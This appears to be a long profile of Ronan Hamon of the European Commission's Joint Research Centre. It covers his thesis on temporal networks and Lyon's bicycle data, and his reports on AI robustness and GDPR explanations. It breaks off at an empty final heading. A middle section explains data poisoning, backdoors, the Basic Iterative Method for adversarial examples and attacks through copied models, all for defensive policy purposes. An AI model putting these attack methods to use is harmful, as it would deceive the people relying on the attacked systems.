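# Ronan Hamon: from signal processing on networks to AI security at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

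## Who is Ronan Hamon, and how did he come to work on AI for the European Commission?

Ronan Hamon is a French applied mathematician who works on the robustness, security and explainability of artificial intelligence (AI). Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly despite errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system gave a particular output. Hamon works in Ispra, in northern Italy, at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission proposes European Union (EU) law, and the JRC gives it scientific advice but does not set policy. He came to this work from other fields, after an engineering degree, a physics doctorate on Lyon's shared bicycles and a period working in underwater acoustics.

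### Toulouse, Lyon, Marseille, La Spezia

The outline of Ronan Hamon's career comes from his short speaker biography on the International Digital Security Forum (IDSF) website. He earned an engineering degree in applied mathematics from INSA Toulouse, a French engineering school, in 2012. That October, he began a doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) de Lyon, according to the professional page of his supervisor, Pierre Borgnat.

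He defended his thesis, *Analyse de réseaux temporels par des méthodes de traitement du signal*, on 30 September 2015 before a jury of eight. Its two directors were Patrick Flandrin, who belonged to the ENS physics laboratory, as Borgnat did, and Céline Robardet, a professor at INSA Lyon who worked in a computer science laboratory. The arrangement suited the subject, since Hamon used signal-processing tools to study temporal networks, which are sets of nodes whose links change over time. The doctorate counts as physics because of the laboratory and the doctoral school, though the work is closer to what most people would call data science.

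Hamon was thinking about misplaced trust in algorithms several years before he had a professional reason to. In the introduction to his thesis, he warned of two risks in working with very large collections of data. People may think that statistical methods produce knowledge automatically, when the methods produce correlations that somebody still has to interpret. They may also trust an algorithm's results without question because the results look mathematical. He was writing about city data and, in passing, about state surveillance and crime-prediction software, not about AI law.

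According to his biography, Hamon then held research positions at Aix-Marseille University and at CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, working on computer vision, audio processing and underwater acoustics. Borgnat lists the same two places in the same order and calls both jobs postdoctoral, though he writes "CMRS" for the second, almost certainly a slip. Neither of them gives dates.

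### The thesis prize and its two dates

Hamon's thesis won a French prize for research on managing transport infrastructure. The infrastructure group Abertis funds the prize through a chair it runs with the engineering school École des Ponts ParisTech and the transport research institute IFSTTAR. Hamon calls it the 2016 Abertis prize, but Borgnat dates it to 2015.

Hamon probably received the award in 2016. His doctoral school announced it as the 2016 prize on 10 May 2016, in ED-PHAST's *Awards and Recognition* (2016). The Spanish news site esmartcity.es (2015) reported in April 2015 that Fanny Mallard and Julien Monteil had shared that year's award. Hamon did not defend his thesis until five months later.

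Borgnat probably dates the prize by edition rather than by award ceremony. Under the rules of a later edition, set out in the Chaire Abertis' *Prix Abertis de gestion des infrastructures de transport et de sécurité routière*, theses defended in 2017 were eligible and the jury was to choose the winners in the first half of 2018. On that calendar, a thesis from September 2015 would compete in the 2015 edition and win in 2016. Borgnat also lists the same prize for another of his students, Gabriel Michau, under 2016, which would clash with Hamon's award if Borgnat were dating by ceremony.

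### Arrival at the Joint Research Centre

According to the Joint Research Centre's *Science and Knowledge Management at the service of the EU citizen*, the JRC has its headquarters in Brussels and research sites in Geel, Ispra, Karlsruhe, Petten and Seville, and the EU's research budget pays for most of its work. Its staff give evidence and technical support to EU policymakers, and by the late 2010s many of them were using AI in this work. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2020) reported a 2018 staff survey that drew 108 replies from 29 units. Almost half of the AI activities in the survey involved machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. The projects included mapping buildings from satellite images and forecasting violent conflict.

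That same volume contains the earliest trace of Hamon at the JRC. It collects the talks from an internal workshop held in Ispra on 5 July 2019. One of them, on how AI can be fooled, is credited to Henrik Junklewitz, "Ronon Hamon", Ignacio Sanchez and Igor Nai-Fovino. Junklewitz gave the talk in a five-minute slot. Hamon may well have been on the staff by that summer, but the written version cites a Commission white paper of February 2020, so somebody revised it after the workshop and could have added his name then.

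Firmer evidence comes from a report published half a year later. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020) described the weaknesses of machine learning for policy makers and suggested how standards and certification might deal with them. The JRC's catalogue dates it 13 January 2020 (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin, 2020). A report of that size takes months to write, so he had probably arrived by 2019. The exact date is not public, and neither his biography nor Borgnat's page gives one. The documents show only that he joined between autumn 2015 and January 2020, after two other jobs in that period.

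Hamon's unit is also uncertain. His biography names only the JRC and Ispra, and a 2022 paper gives the same affiliation without a unit. His colleagues' projects suggest a group that works on digital security, though they don't prove which unit he belongs to. At the 2019 workshop, for example, Junklewitz also presented work on tracing abuse videos to the cameras that recorded them.

He does not explain in his biography why he moved from acoustics to AI policy, but the Commission's interest in AI is easier to trace. It published an AI strategy in April 2018 and a plan coordinated with the member states that December. A new Commission took office in December 2019, determined, as Hamon and colleagues put it, to foster and regulate AI at EU level. Nativi and colleagues concluded from their workshop that the JRC should use its expertise in developing the coming rules. Someone who understood the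 mathematics of machine learning and could write for officials was useful in Ispra then.

### The two laws behind his work

Nearly everything he has published since relates to two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. It gives people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them, and Hamon and his colleagues interpret these as including being able to ask for an explanation. The GDPR also requires a Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA), an analysis of the risks to the people concerned, before any high-risk processing.

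The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI products whether or not they use personal data. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Van Dyck, De Wulf and Devroe, *Cybersecurity under the AI Act*). Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which must meet standards of robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15. Article 55 sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine this division in detail in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

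Hamon published his first JRC report before the AI Act was proposed, when the GDPR was the main binding text he had to work with. He had a draft of the Act to write about from 2021, and the Act became law in 2024.

### The people he writes with

Hamon rarely publishes alone. Henrik Junklewitz, also at the JRC in Ispra, is his closest collaborator. The two wrote a short paper for a machine learning conference workshop, *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test* (2022), urging researchers who study attacks on AI to work on more realistic cases. Ignacio Sanchez, listed in the JRC catalogue as Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin, has been a co-author since the first report.

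Others join the three of them for particular subjects. Akos Kriston, David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez worked with them to edit *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (2023), a volume that came out of an online workshop the JRC held the year before. Josep Soler Garrido joined them for a journal article, *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (2024). Gianclaudio Malgieri and Paul de Hert, scholars of data protection law, have written with Hamon on explanations under the GDPR. The group deals with the new law most directly in the JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), which appeared while the Act was still a proposal.

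| Year | Work | Names, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hamon and colleagues, JRC report on robustness and explainability | Hamon, Junklewitz, Sanchez |
| 2020 | Talk on fooling AI, in Nativi and colleagues | Junklewitz, Hamon, Sanchez, Nai-Fovino |
| 2022 | Hamon and Junklewitz, workshop paper | Hamon, Junklewitz (equal contribution) |
| 2023 | Kriston and colleagues, volume on vehicles | Kriston, Hamon, Fernández Llorca, Junklewitz, Sánchez, Gómez (editors) |
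| 2023 | Joint Research Centre, report on the AI Act | Junklewitz, Hamon and others |
| 2024 | Hamon and colleagues, article in *IEEE Access* | Hamon, Junklewitz, Soler Garrido, Sanchez |

Junklewitz is an author of every work listed. Hamon is listed first on three, but this doesn't necessarily mean he led the work. The 2020 report may simply list Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez in alphabetical order, and the two authors declared equal contributions to the 2022 paper. The 2024 article is better evidence that he led, because Soler Garrido comes before Sanchez, so the order isn't alphabetical. In many technical fields, the first author of such an article is the person who did most of the work.

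### Whose opinions are these?

The 2020 JRC report is hard to quote as Hamon's own opinion, because he and two colleagues signed it without marking who wrote which parts, and the JRC published it as a contribution to policy making. Its recommendations don't commit the Commission either, since the report opens with a notice that its scientific content "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission".

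JRC staff write about laws that their own employer has drafted, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether they soften their criticism. Nolte, Rateike and Finck, who are outside the Commission, state that their paper aims to identify the legal shortcomings of the AI Act's security provisions. A JRC report would be unlikely to state that aim. Yet the 2023 report does not seem to have been written only to defend the Commission's draft, because its summary acknowledges that meeting the proposed cybersecurity requirement may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging AI techniques.

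Hamon's publications vary in how clearly they show his own views. The thesis is the only one he wrote alone, and it predates his work on AI policy. The 2022 paper comes nearest to a personal statement from his JRC years. It has two authors, carries no Commission disclaimer and uses the phrase "we argue", although both men listed the JRC as their affiliation. The 2024 article, submitted to a scientific journal, has four authors. The vehicle volume is the weakest guide to his opinions, because an editor can include a chapter without agreeing with it. If a claim recurs over several years with different co-authors, it is fair to assume Hamon believes it. A claim that appears once, in a report with several authors, can only be attributed to "Hamon and colleagues".

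### Present post

Hamon's title is scientific project officer, according to both the biography and the forum's list of participants, IDSF's *Speakers*. He lists his research interests as the robustness, security and explainability of AI and machine learning, and the use of machine learning in cybersecurity and automated driving. He therefore works on protecting AI systems and on using AI to defend computer systems. His interest in driving fits the volume he helped to edit in 2023.

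The biography has no date. The 2022 workshop paper is the latest dated work that gives his JRC address, and the 2024 *IEEE Access* article is his most recent dated publication. No announcement of a new post in 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though people in such jobs often move without one. The JRC is still active in his field. When it signed a cooperation agreement with Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in June 2026, experts and policy makers at the event discussed the growing reliance on AI and the cybersecurity problems that come with it, according to CNR. Hamon is most likely still in Ispra working on those problems, but the evidence for this is about two years old.

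## What did he work on before he turned to AI policy?

In his thesis, Hamon looked for a way to describe how temporal networks change over time. Mathematicians have many tools for studying fixed networks, or graphs, but when he wrote the thesis they had far fewer for temporal ones. His test case was Vélo'v, Lyon's shared-bicycle system, where the stations are the nodes and bicycle trips between them are the links.

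### What standard methods found in the bicycle data

Cyclocity, the JCDecaux subsidiary that runs Vélo'v, gave Hamon's research project a record of the roughly 6.5 million trips made in 2011. Each entry included the trip's start and end times and stations, the bicycle's number and an anonymous number for the rider. Entries for annual subscribers also included age, sex and postcode.

Hamon started with standard methods. Working with social scientists, he reduced each of 50,480 annual subscribers to a profile of 21 numbers describing how much they rode and how evenly their trips were spread across the week and the year. The team then grouped the profiles with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each profile to the nearest of K group centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. The team had to choose K themselves, and by the usual measure the groups separated best when K was two or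 three. But three groups only divided heavy, medium and light riders, so they settled on nine. Hamon acknowledged that the data contained no ready-made typology, so the nine classes are a convenient way to divide a continuum.

They still show how unevenly people used the system. The 526 members of the most active class averaged 694 trips in the year, and four out of five were men. The 2,577 members of the least active class averaged 2.8 trips, and slightly more than half were women. The four most active classes held 29% of subscribers but made about 75% of subscribers' trips. Members of another class rode often but only for about three months. Their median age was 24 and 47% of them took their first trip in the last quarter of the year, so Hamon took them to be students who had just arrived in Lyon.

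Between 7 and 9 on weekday mornings, the average station was empty 11% of the time and full 10% of the time. People rode down from the hill of Croix-Rousse but did not ride back up, so at almost any hour the station on its main square was out of bicycles on about 60% of days, although the operator sent trucks to refill it. These figures come from a method that uses the trips to infer when a station was empty or full. Hamon had not yet been able to check the method against real station records, so he did not go on to cluster the stations by when they were empty or full. He did show a simpler clustering into six groups, based on availability data. Stations in one group, near the bars and theatres of the city centre, tended to fill up in the evening.

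He acknowledged that he knew the age and sex only of annual subscribers, who made 67% of the trips, and that he could not learn from the data why anyone chose a bicycle over a bus. The project was to include interviews to find out. His guess about the students illustrates the gap between correlation and knowledge that worried him in his introduction. He had also written there that people who trust an algorithm can get locked into its designer's way of thinking. That concern applies to the nine classes too, since K-means would have produced seven or twelve just as readily.

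These analyses also lost most of the timing. Adding up all the trips in a morning makes two links that were active one after the other look simultaneous. Hamon wanted to keep the network and its timing together, so he turned to signal processing, which has long been used to study things that vary.

### Turning a graph into signals

Yutaka Shimada and colleagues had published the basic transformation in 2012. It starts with a table of distances, Δ, between every pair of nodes i and j:

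δᵢⱼ = 0 if i and j are the same node
δᵢⱼ = 1 if they are linked
δᵢⱼ = w if they are not linked, where w is slightly more than 1

In the table, any two unlinked nodes are w apart, whether they share a neighbour or are at opposite ends of the network.

The next step, classical multidimensional scaling, places the nodes as points in space so that the straight-line distances between them match the table. One squares every entry to get Δ⁽²⁾ and then centres the result, so that every row and column sums to zero:

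B = −½ J Δ⁽²⁾ J, where J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here n is the number of nodes, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The eigenvectors of B give the directions in which the cloud of points spreads out, and each eigenvalue measures how far it spreads in that direction. The coordinates are

X = Q₊ Λ₊^½

where Λ₊ holds the positive eigenvalues, largest first, and Q₊ the matching eigenvectors. Each column of X lists the position of every node along one dimension. Plotted in node order, that column is a curve, and Hamon treats it as a signal. A graph of n nodes gives at most n − 1 of them.

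If w is too large, no arrangement of points can match the table. Hamon, Borgnat and colleagues derived an upper limit of √(n/(n−2)) in *From graphs to signals and back* (2016). The thesis has √(n/(n−1)), apparently because of a slip in the last line of the same derivation, but the error was harmless because this value is below the correct limit. In *Duality between Temporal Networks and Signals* (2018), Hamon, Borgnat and colleagues used the simpler rule w = 1 + 1/n, which gives 1.25 for four nodes and always falls just under the 2016 limit.

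### A ring of four nodes

Take four nodes in a ring, each linked to the two beside it. Neighbours are 1 apart and opposite nodes are 1.25 apart. The eigenvalues of B are w²/2, w²/2 and (2 − w²)/2, along with a zero that carries no information. The three signals are:

| Signal | Eigenvalue | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 | 0 |
| Second | 0.78 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
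| Third | 0.22 | 0.234 | −0.234 | 0.234 | −0.234 |

The two leading signals each make one full oscillation around the ring, a quarter-turn apart, like a sine and a cosine. Plotted together, they form a square. The weak third signal appears because the diagonals are only 1.25, while a flat square with sides of 1 would have diagonals of 1.41. The square therefore has to buckle, with alternate corners moving up and down.

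The links can be recovered from the distances between nodes. Between nodes 1 and 2, the squared differences are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, which sum to 1, so the nodes are 1 apart and linked. Nodes 1 and 3 differ only in the first signal, by 1.25, so they are not linked. Without the third signal, neighbours are 0.88 apart and opposite nodes are still 1.25 apart, so the four shortest distances still match the four links.

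Larger graphs are less forgiving. In one 60-node example from the 2016 paper, removing only the weakest signal mixed up the distances so badly that no cut-off could separate links from non-links. Hamon and colleagues dealt with this by giving stronger signals more weight:

dᵢⱼ = √( Σ_c u_c^α (x_ic − x_jc)² )

Here x_ic is the value of signal c at node i, u_c is the energy of that signal (the normalised sum of its squared values), and α sets how much the energy counts. With α = 2, the links and non-links separated again.

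Once a graph has been converted into a set of signals, a Fourier transform can break each signal into its frequencies, which depend on the graph's structure. Rings produce pure oscillations. A network with three tight communities produces two strong signals with flat steps, one per community, and their energy is concentrated at low frequencies. Random graphs show no clear pattern. Hamon and his co-authors also used this method to clean up a ring with some stray links. They kept only the five lowest frequencies and converted the result back into a graph, which removed the stray links and strengthened the ring.

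### Numbering the nodes

All this depends on the order of the nodes. If someone lists the ring as 1, 3, 2, 4, the first signal becomes 0.625, −0.625, 0, 0. The largest part of its strength is now at two oscillations per ring, where before all of it was at one, although the network is the same. Real data rarely arrives in a helpful order, so Hamon needed a way to find one.

He used a known puzzle from graph theory, the cyclic bandwidth sum problem. Give each node u a label π(u), and measure the gap between two labels around a circle, so that the last label is next to the first:

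d(u, v) = min( |π(u) − π(v)|, n − |π(u) − π(v)| )

The aim is to minimize the sum of these gaps over all links. For the ring, the sum is 4 in its natural order and 6 in the scrambled one. Problems like this are generally too hard to solve exactly on large graphs, so Hamon wrote a heuristic, a shortcut that usually gives a good answer, and named it mach.

The method works in two stages. In the first, it starts from a node with few links and repeatedly moves to the unvisited neighbour whose own neighbours overlap most with those of the current node. When the current node has no unvisited neighbours, it starts a new path, and it continues until every node is on a path. In the second stage, it takes the paths from longest to shortest and inserts each into a single list, forwards or backwards, wherever the total stays lowest.

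Mach did well in tests on orderly graphs and less well elsewhere. It found the lowest possible total on every path, ring, wheel and other standard graph for which mathematicians had proved what it was, up to 448 nodes. On 27 networks from science and engineering, its totals averaged 55% to 76% lower, depending on the collection, than those of gvns, the only earlier heuristic for this problem. The comparison favoured gvns, because Hamon compared gvns's best of 50 runs with mach's median. On random graphs mach did 2% to 23% worse than gvns. It also did badly on grids, where symmetry offers several sensible routes, most of which don't give the lowest total.

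Hamon compared mach with hla, a method for the non-circular version of the puzzle. On networks with communities, hla reached lower totals than mach. But on rings with a few random shortcuts, mach usually followed the ring more closely. Hamon concluded that the order with the lowest total does not always best reflect the network's structure. He used the puzzle only as a stand-in, and he admitted that a "coherent" numbering is hard to define. This is a weakness because every later frequency pattern depends on the numbering.

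### Following a network through time

To study a temporal network, Hamon cut it into snapshots, then renumbered and transformed each one separately. This produced one frequency map per time step, too many to read by eye, so he needed to find the few patterns that recurred.

For this he borrowed nonnegative matrix factorisation from audio research, where engineers use it to separate a voice from the instruments in a recording. Each frequency map becomes one column of a large matrix V. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to V:

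V ≈ WH, found by minimising D(V | WH) + γP(H)

Each column of W is a frequency pattern, and the matching row of H gives its strength at each moment. To measure the mismatch, D, Hamon and colleagues chose the Itakura–Saito divergence, which is common in audio work and equals x/y − log(x/y) − 1 for each pair of entries. P(H) penalises sudden jumps in strength, and γ sets the weight of that penalty. To interpret a pattern, they took its share of the original frequencies at each time step, transformed that share back into signals and turned the signals back into links.

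Hamon applied this decomposition to the bicycle network in the last chapter of his thesis. The results are easier to judge in the 2018 paper, which uses a network whose real pattern is known. It comes from a primary school with ten classes, where 226 children and 10 teachers wore sensors that recorded face-to-face contact. During lessons, the contacts most resembled an artificial network with 9 to 15 communities, and during breaks and lunch one with 3 to 6. When the team had the algorithm find two patterns, without giving it the timetable, one dominated lessons and the other dominated lunch. Transformed back into a network, the lesson pattern showed the separate classes. The lunch pattern showed two loose groups, younger and older children, which fits a school that served lunch in two sittings.

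However, the researchers chose the number of patterns according to what they expected to find, and set γ by trial. The method also separated the structures imperfectly in an artificial network they had built. In the period when the network combined a ring with three communities, the two ended up in the same pattern. The method seems best suited to exploring data when one already has some idea of what is there.

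### Marseille and La Spezia

His two postdoctoral posts are much harder to describe, because he names the subjects he worked on in those years without connecting them to particular projects. He almost certainly did his work on underwater acoustics at the NATO centre in La Spezia.

Hamon's move from networks to audio processing was a small step, because the factorisation method in his network research came from music analysis. In the 2018 paper, he and his colleagues thanked Cédric Févotte, who had helped to develop the method for analysing music.

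## What did his first JRC work say about making AI reliable and explainable?

In a 2020 report, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez reviewed the weaknesses of machine learning and the remedies for them. Hamon then studied one problem from that report with legal scholars, asking whether organisations can give people the explanations they are due under the GDPR when a complex model has made the decision. In papers from 2021 and 2022, they concluded that explanations will sometimes fall short of the legal standard, and that organisations should then offer other safeguards as well.

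### Transparency, reliability and data protection

Hamon and colleagues organized the 2020 report around three topics. One was transparency, which they divided into three levels. At the lowest, outsiders know a model's operations and parameters. At the next, they also know how the developers built it, including the training data and test results. At the highest, people understand why the model gives the outputs it does, which was generally not possible with AI systems in 2020. People can therefore have full access to a neural network, including its millions of parameters, and still not know why it refused a loan.

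Reliability here means much the same as robustness. The main example was the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's software switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle and as an unknown static object. It finally classified the pedestrian as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact, and placed the bicycle in the car's path with 1.2 seconds left. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crossing, and no attack on the car was involved.

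Data protection matters because a model can memorise its training data. Researchers had recovered credit card numbers from an autocompletion model trained on large amounts of text.

### How attackers exploit a model

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. False examples can worsen the model's overall performance or plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker exploits later. If a system keeps retraining on new data, the attacker can feed it harmless-looking examples that gradually shift its decisions. Many developers also build on models that others trained, which may already contain a backdoor.

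Adversarial examples work on a finished model. The attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. One standard recipe, the Basic Iterative Method, repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and L measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would increase that error. The attacker changes every pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and "clip" keeps each pixel close to its original value. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and the attack changes all of them at once in the direction that increases the error.

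Hamon and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a school bus. A widely used image classifier recognised the original but, with high confidence, mislabelled an altered version that a person could hardly tell apart from it.

The method needs the model's parameters, but keeping them secret is weak protection. An attacker can query the model, train an approximate copy on its outputs, and use the copy to create examples that often fool the original too.

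The last category, model flaws, covers weaknesses in the mathematics of learning itself, such as an architecture that is very sensitive to noise. It is the vaguest category and overlaps with adversarial examples, which also exploit such weaknesses.

### Defences and their limits

| Defence | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Stop poisoning | The most important cases may need a person to check |
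| Robust learning | Resist adversarial examples | Likely to reduce performance, and attackers adapt |
| Extensive testing | Find failures on unusual or degraded inputs | Covers only the conditions testers think of |
| Formal verification | Prove that small changes don't alter the output | Did not scale to large networks |
| Differential privacy (adding noise during training) | Hide individual records | Can greatly reduce accuracy |
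| Federated learning (each party keeps its own data) | Avoid pooling sensitive data | Some information still leaks through the model |
| Training on encrypted data | Let an outside contractor train the model | Very slow |

Research on robust learning had already become an arms race between attackers and defenders. One defence, distillation, made models less sensitive to adversarial examples until attackers broke it. Other researchers then improved it, and Hamon and colleagues expected the cycle to continue, as it has for decades in ordinary cybersecurity.

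Formal verification offers an actual proof. For a known input x, it aims to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

so no change smaller than ε can alter the model's answer. But the proof covers only the surroundings of inputs that somebody already has. A company that sells malware detection would like to prove that its model never passes a malicious file as safe. Nobody can list every malicious file, so it can only prove that small variations on known ones will not get through.

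### Four recommendations

Hamon and colleagues proposed extending the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to any automated system that could harm people's rights or interests, even one that handles no personal data. One example was machines that use computer vision to move around public spaces. For critical uses with no safe technical solution, they wanted a person to make the final decision.

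They also called for standard methods of testing robustness, including tests on data from outside the training set. A system that keeps learning may behave quite differently a few updates after approval, so they asked whether certificates should expire. Common European test methods have been slow to arrive. In its *Robustness guideline*, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as under development.

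Their other two recommendations concerned developers. One was a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and fixes, because many machine learning engineers come from statistics and know little about security. The other was "explainability by design", meaning that developers plan from the start how they will explain a system that could affect fundamental rights.

These proposals are sensible, but the authors called them "avenues for reflection" and set no thresholds for passing a test. They also expected too much of explanations. They wrote that a sound explanation guarantees that the correlations a model has found are causal, an idea Hamon dropped within two years.

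### What has dated since 2020

The authors reported that AI researchers agreed human-level intelligence was unlikely in the coming decades. They considered AI that could replace people in almost any work too remote to be relevant when discussing current systems, and they did not expect algorithms to replace human operators in the foreseeable future. None of this is a safe assumption in late 2026, when AI agents complete long software and research tasks on their own and have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

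Their description of the technology is also dated. They described most AI applications as learning from labelled examples, and their list of attacks does not include hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. Their central warning still holds, because nobody can guarantee that a large model will withstand a determined attacker.

### What the GDPR promises

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later.

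Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a law authorises it. Even then, the safeguards include the right to ask for a human to step in, to give one's own view and to contest the result.

A right to an explanation of the particular decision appears only in recital 71. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding by themselves, so lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

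In 2020, Hamon and his JRC colleagues stayed out of that dispute. They argued on practical grounds that a human reviewer cannot correct a decision, and the person affected cannot properly contest it, unless they understand how the machine reached it. They were already drawing on legal research by Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argued in *Multi layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* for several layers of explanation, from general information about an algorithm to the legal justification of an individual decision. In his later work with Malgieri, Hamon adopted a version in which the explanation depends on risk. General information may be enough for a low-risk system, but a high-risk one may call for an explanation of the individual decision.

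### A loan and a chest X-ray

The group first tested these requirements in *Impossible Explanations?*, a 2021 paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, using the example of a hypothetical hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2022) added the example of a bank that scores loan applicants.

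The bank is the easier case. Its data fit in a table, and one can score applicants with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about each person. Take an invented version with two facts, debt as a share of yearly income (d) and the number of missed payments (m):

z = −2 + 3d + 0.5m
probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An applicant with debts of 60% of income and two missed payments gets z = 0.8, which means a 69% probability of default. If the bank refuses anyone above 50%, it can explain the refusal exactly. The applicant would have got the loan with no missed payments, which would have lowered the probability to 45%, or with debts below a third of income. But the bank cannot show that missed payments cause defaults, because the model has learned only that the two went together in past data.

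Explanations that describe what would have changed a result are called counterfactuals, and they can be true but not very useful. In an example from the 2020 report, a student is refused a scholarship. One of the three ways the student could have won it combined a mathematics mark above 11, which the student already had, with a class average in physics below 11 instead of 13. The student can't control how classmates perform, but this explanation would be a good reason to challenge the scoring rule.

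In the hospital scenario, a patient arrives with symptoms and a suspicious blood test, but no doctor will be free for hours. The patient can let an automated system decide from a chest X-ray whether COVID-19 is likely. Article 22 applies because the diagnosis affects the patient's treatment and state of mind.

Hamon and colleagues used a deep neural network, ResNet-50, which was 99% accurate overall but detected 85% of COVID cases. At most about one in fifteen test images can have shown COVID, because otherwise the missed cases alone would have pushed the error rate above 1%. On a ward where half the patients were infected, the same miss rate would limit accuracy to 92.5%.

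The hospital can tell the patient in advance how the system works in general and how often it fails. Afterwards it can give the probability and a map of the areas that influenced the result, but it cannot say what in those areas indicates COVID. For the bank's table, a method called SHAP can estimate how much each fact moved the score. An exact calculation considers every subset of the facts, about a thousand for 10 facts and a million for 20. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, too many for an exact calculation, and a single pixel would mean nothing to a patient anyway.

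The authors thought the whole field was moving this way, toward richer data, larger models and more complicated training. They thought a generally understandable explanation might be impossible in the X-ray case. They also wrote that current machine learning, particularly deep learning, cannot establish clear causal links between inputs and decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantee Hamon and his JRC colleagues had promised in 2020.

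### Between a ban and a breach

If the GDPR requires a satisfactory explanation every time, regulators must therefore either prohibit advanced systems that cannot provide one or allow them and tolerate breaches of the law's transparency duties.

Hamon and colleagues looked for a third option in the wording of the GDPR. Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information about a system's logic, which need not be a full explanation. Article 22 and recital 71 provide several safeguards, including human review and the right to contest a decision. They therefore argued that where the best available explanation is inadequate, the organisation should add to it.

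The bank and the hospital could also disclose information from the DPIA, which both would have to carry out. Each would describe the system's logic, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks, ask for the views of those affected and publish at least part of the result. Much of this doesn't require looking inside the model. The bank can check its training data for bias against minorities, and the hospital can count wrong diagnoses in each group of patients and send people from groups the system serves badly to a doctor. The authors acknowledged the objection that such checks may require more sensitive data about the people they protect.

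The other addition is a justification test, which would require the organisation to defend the system under the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, such as fairness, accuracy and using data only for a stated purpose. Explainability would then be one consideration among several. If a medical system performs well enough to save lives, that might justify its lack of human-readable explanations. Full technical openness also has a drawback, because it helps attackers.

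The proposal does more for regulators than for the individual. A patient who learns that the hospital has checked the system's error rates still does not know why the system gave their particular result. The organisation also writes its own data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR does not require it to publish.

Hamon's later work on explainability is limited. He returned to the subject as second author of the 2023 JRC report on automated vehicles by Kriston and colleagues.

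### Would simpler models solve the problem?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can understand from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* applies a similar argument to the law. Explanations added afterwards are approximations that become less reliable as models grow more complex. They may be wrong or create undeserved trust in the system. On this view, the right to an explanation is workable only with interpretable models, and the lost accuracy matters less than it seems because there are other reasons to limit automated decisions.

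This is a strong objection in the bank's case. Hamon and his JRC colleagues noted in 2020 that simple models with well-chosen inputs can sometimes compete with complex ones. A bank that picks an opaque model for a small gain in accuracy has created its own dilemma. Many lenders seem to be choosing opaque models. XGBoost, a more complex method that is hard to interpret, has become a preferred tool for credit scoring, according to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*.

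For X-rays, a simple model is much harder to build, and good performance may not make up for opacity. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* reports that Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington found that AI models for detecting COVID in chest X-rays tended to take shortcuts. A model might, for example, treat old age as a sign of infection. Such a model can score well in tests but fail at another hospital. Lee's team used explanation methods to find the shortcuts, so these methods can be valuable to an auditor even when they mean little to a patient.

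Medical researchers remain divided over explainable AI. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend its methods against experts who consider them too unreliable for guidelines and standards. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, are closer to Hamon's position. They want institutions to explain why doctors should rely on a system, including how its makers tested it and who audits it, but not necessarily each decision the system makes.

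### The 2025 ruling and the AI Act

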